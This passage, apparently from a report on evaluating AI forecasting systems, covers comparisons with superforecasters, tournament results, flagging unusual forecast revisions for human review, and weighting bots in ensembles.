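Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these comparisons use human forecasts from July 2024, which the superforecasters made mostly alone and with little updating. The human sample of market questions is also small, with only 57 resolved by August. Cassi's adjusted score on market questions was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters', but that difference is smaller than its standard error, which the confidence intervals in Dominus' analysis imply is about 0.012. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the fall of 2026.

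AI systems also rank near the top in open competitions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first, fourth and fifth. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. The strongest systems are usually specialised, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

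### Comparing versions of one system

A developer can use the old version of a system as the peer for the new one and run both through the same controlled test. If the old version's responsiveness, measured against outcomes, is 0.70, a new version that is 1.4 times as responsive is close to ideal, at 0.98, while one that is 1.8 times as responsive overreacts, at 1.26.

Accuracy scores alone often can't show whether a model update helped. Metaculus runs bots with nearly the same prompt on different models. In spring 2026, its GPT-5.1 bot had an average spot Peer score of 11.3 (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), and its GPT-5.2 bot had 8.6 (5.1 to 12.1). Both used high reasoning effort and the same news service. Even with almost 300 questions per bot, the intervals are too wide to show whether the newer model was slightly worse or the difference was due to chance. A paired comparison on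 the shared questions would be more precise, and tests with controlled news could show whether the two models respond to it differently.

### Flagging unusual revisions

Organisations that rely on an AI forecaster may want to find mistakes before outcomes are known. An evaluator can predict each of the system's revisions from its peers' average revision and its own usual slope and drift, then flag revisions that are far from the prediction. Suppose the peers raise a forecast by 0.40 in log-odds. A system with a slope of 1.27 and a drift of 0.05 should raise its forecast by about 0.56, but it lowers it by 0.20. If its revisions usually miss the prediction by about 0.25, the evaluator would flag this one, because it misses by 0.76, about three times as much as usual.

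A person can then read the documents the system used. The system may have misread an article, answered a different question or, as in the Gulf of America example, found something its peers missed. In that last case, automatically moving its forecast towards those of its peers would discard what it found.

The threshold for flagging revisions depends on how many a person can check. If the misses follow a normal distribution, flagging those larger than two standard deviations selects about 5% of revisions, or ten a day for a system that makes 200. A threshold of three standard deviations selects about one every two days. The person should also check some randomly chosen revisions, without knowing which were flagged, to learn whether flagged revisions contain more mistakes than the rest. Some of these random checks should cover events where all the systems made large revisions, since comparing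 the systems with each other won't reveal a mistake they all made.

### Weighting systems in an ensemble

Many leading forecasters already combine several forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a supervising agent to reconcile different forecasts of the same event, then adjusts the result statistically to counter the models' biases. Cassi's system also combines several models and has another model analyse their reasoning.

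Measures of responsiveness could improve this step when the systems have the same evidence. Dividing each system's revision by its responsiveness gives an estimate of the ideal revision. Suppose one system has a responsiveness of 0.5 and revises by 0.5, while another has a responsiveness of 0.9 and revises by 0.9. Both imply an ideal revision of 1. But if each revision has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, dividing by responsiveness raises that standard deviation to 1.0 for the first system and 0.56 for the second. If their errors are independent, the best weights for averaging the two estimates are about 24% and 76%.

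A simpler method is to multiply the group's average revision by a constant k. This also works when the systems have different evidence, because the aim is to improve the average rather than judge the individual systems. The evaluator should estimate k on one set of events and test it on another, because a k fitted to chance results in past events will make future forecasts worse.

Weighting systems by how closely they match their peers would be a mistake for the same reasons as training them to match their peers. The developer of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring Metaculus tournament, did the opposite and included Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with the other models'.

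Adding weak systems can also make an ensemble worse. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored 4.5 points below the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored only about 2 points below them. A team of four did best, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, while a team of the top ten almost matched them.
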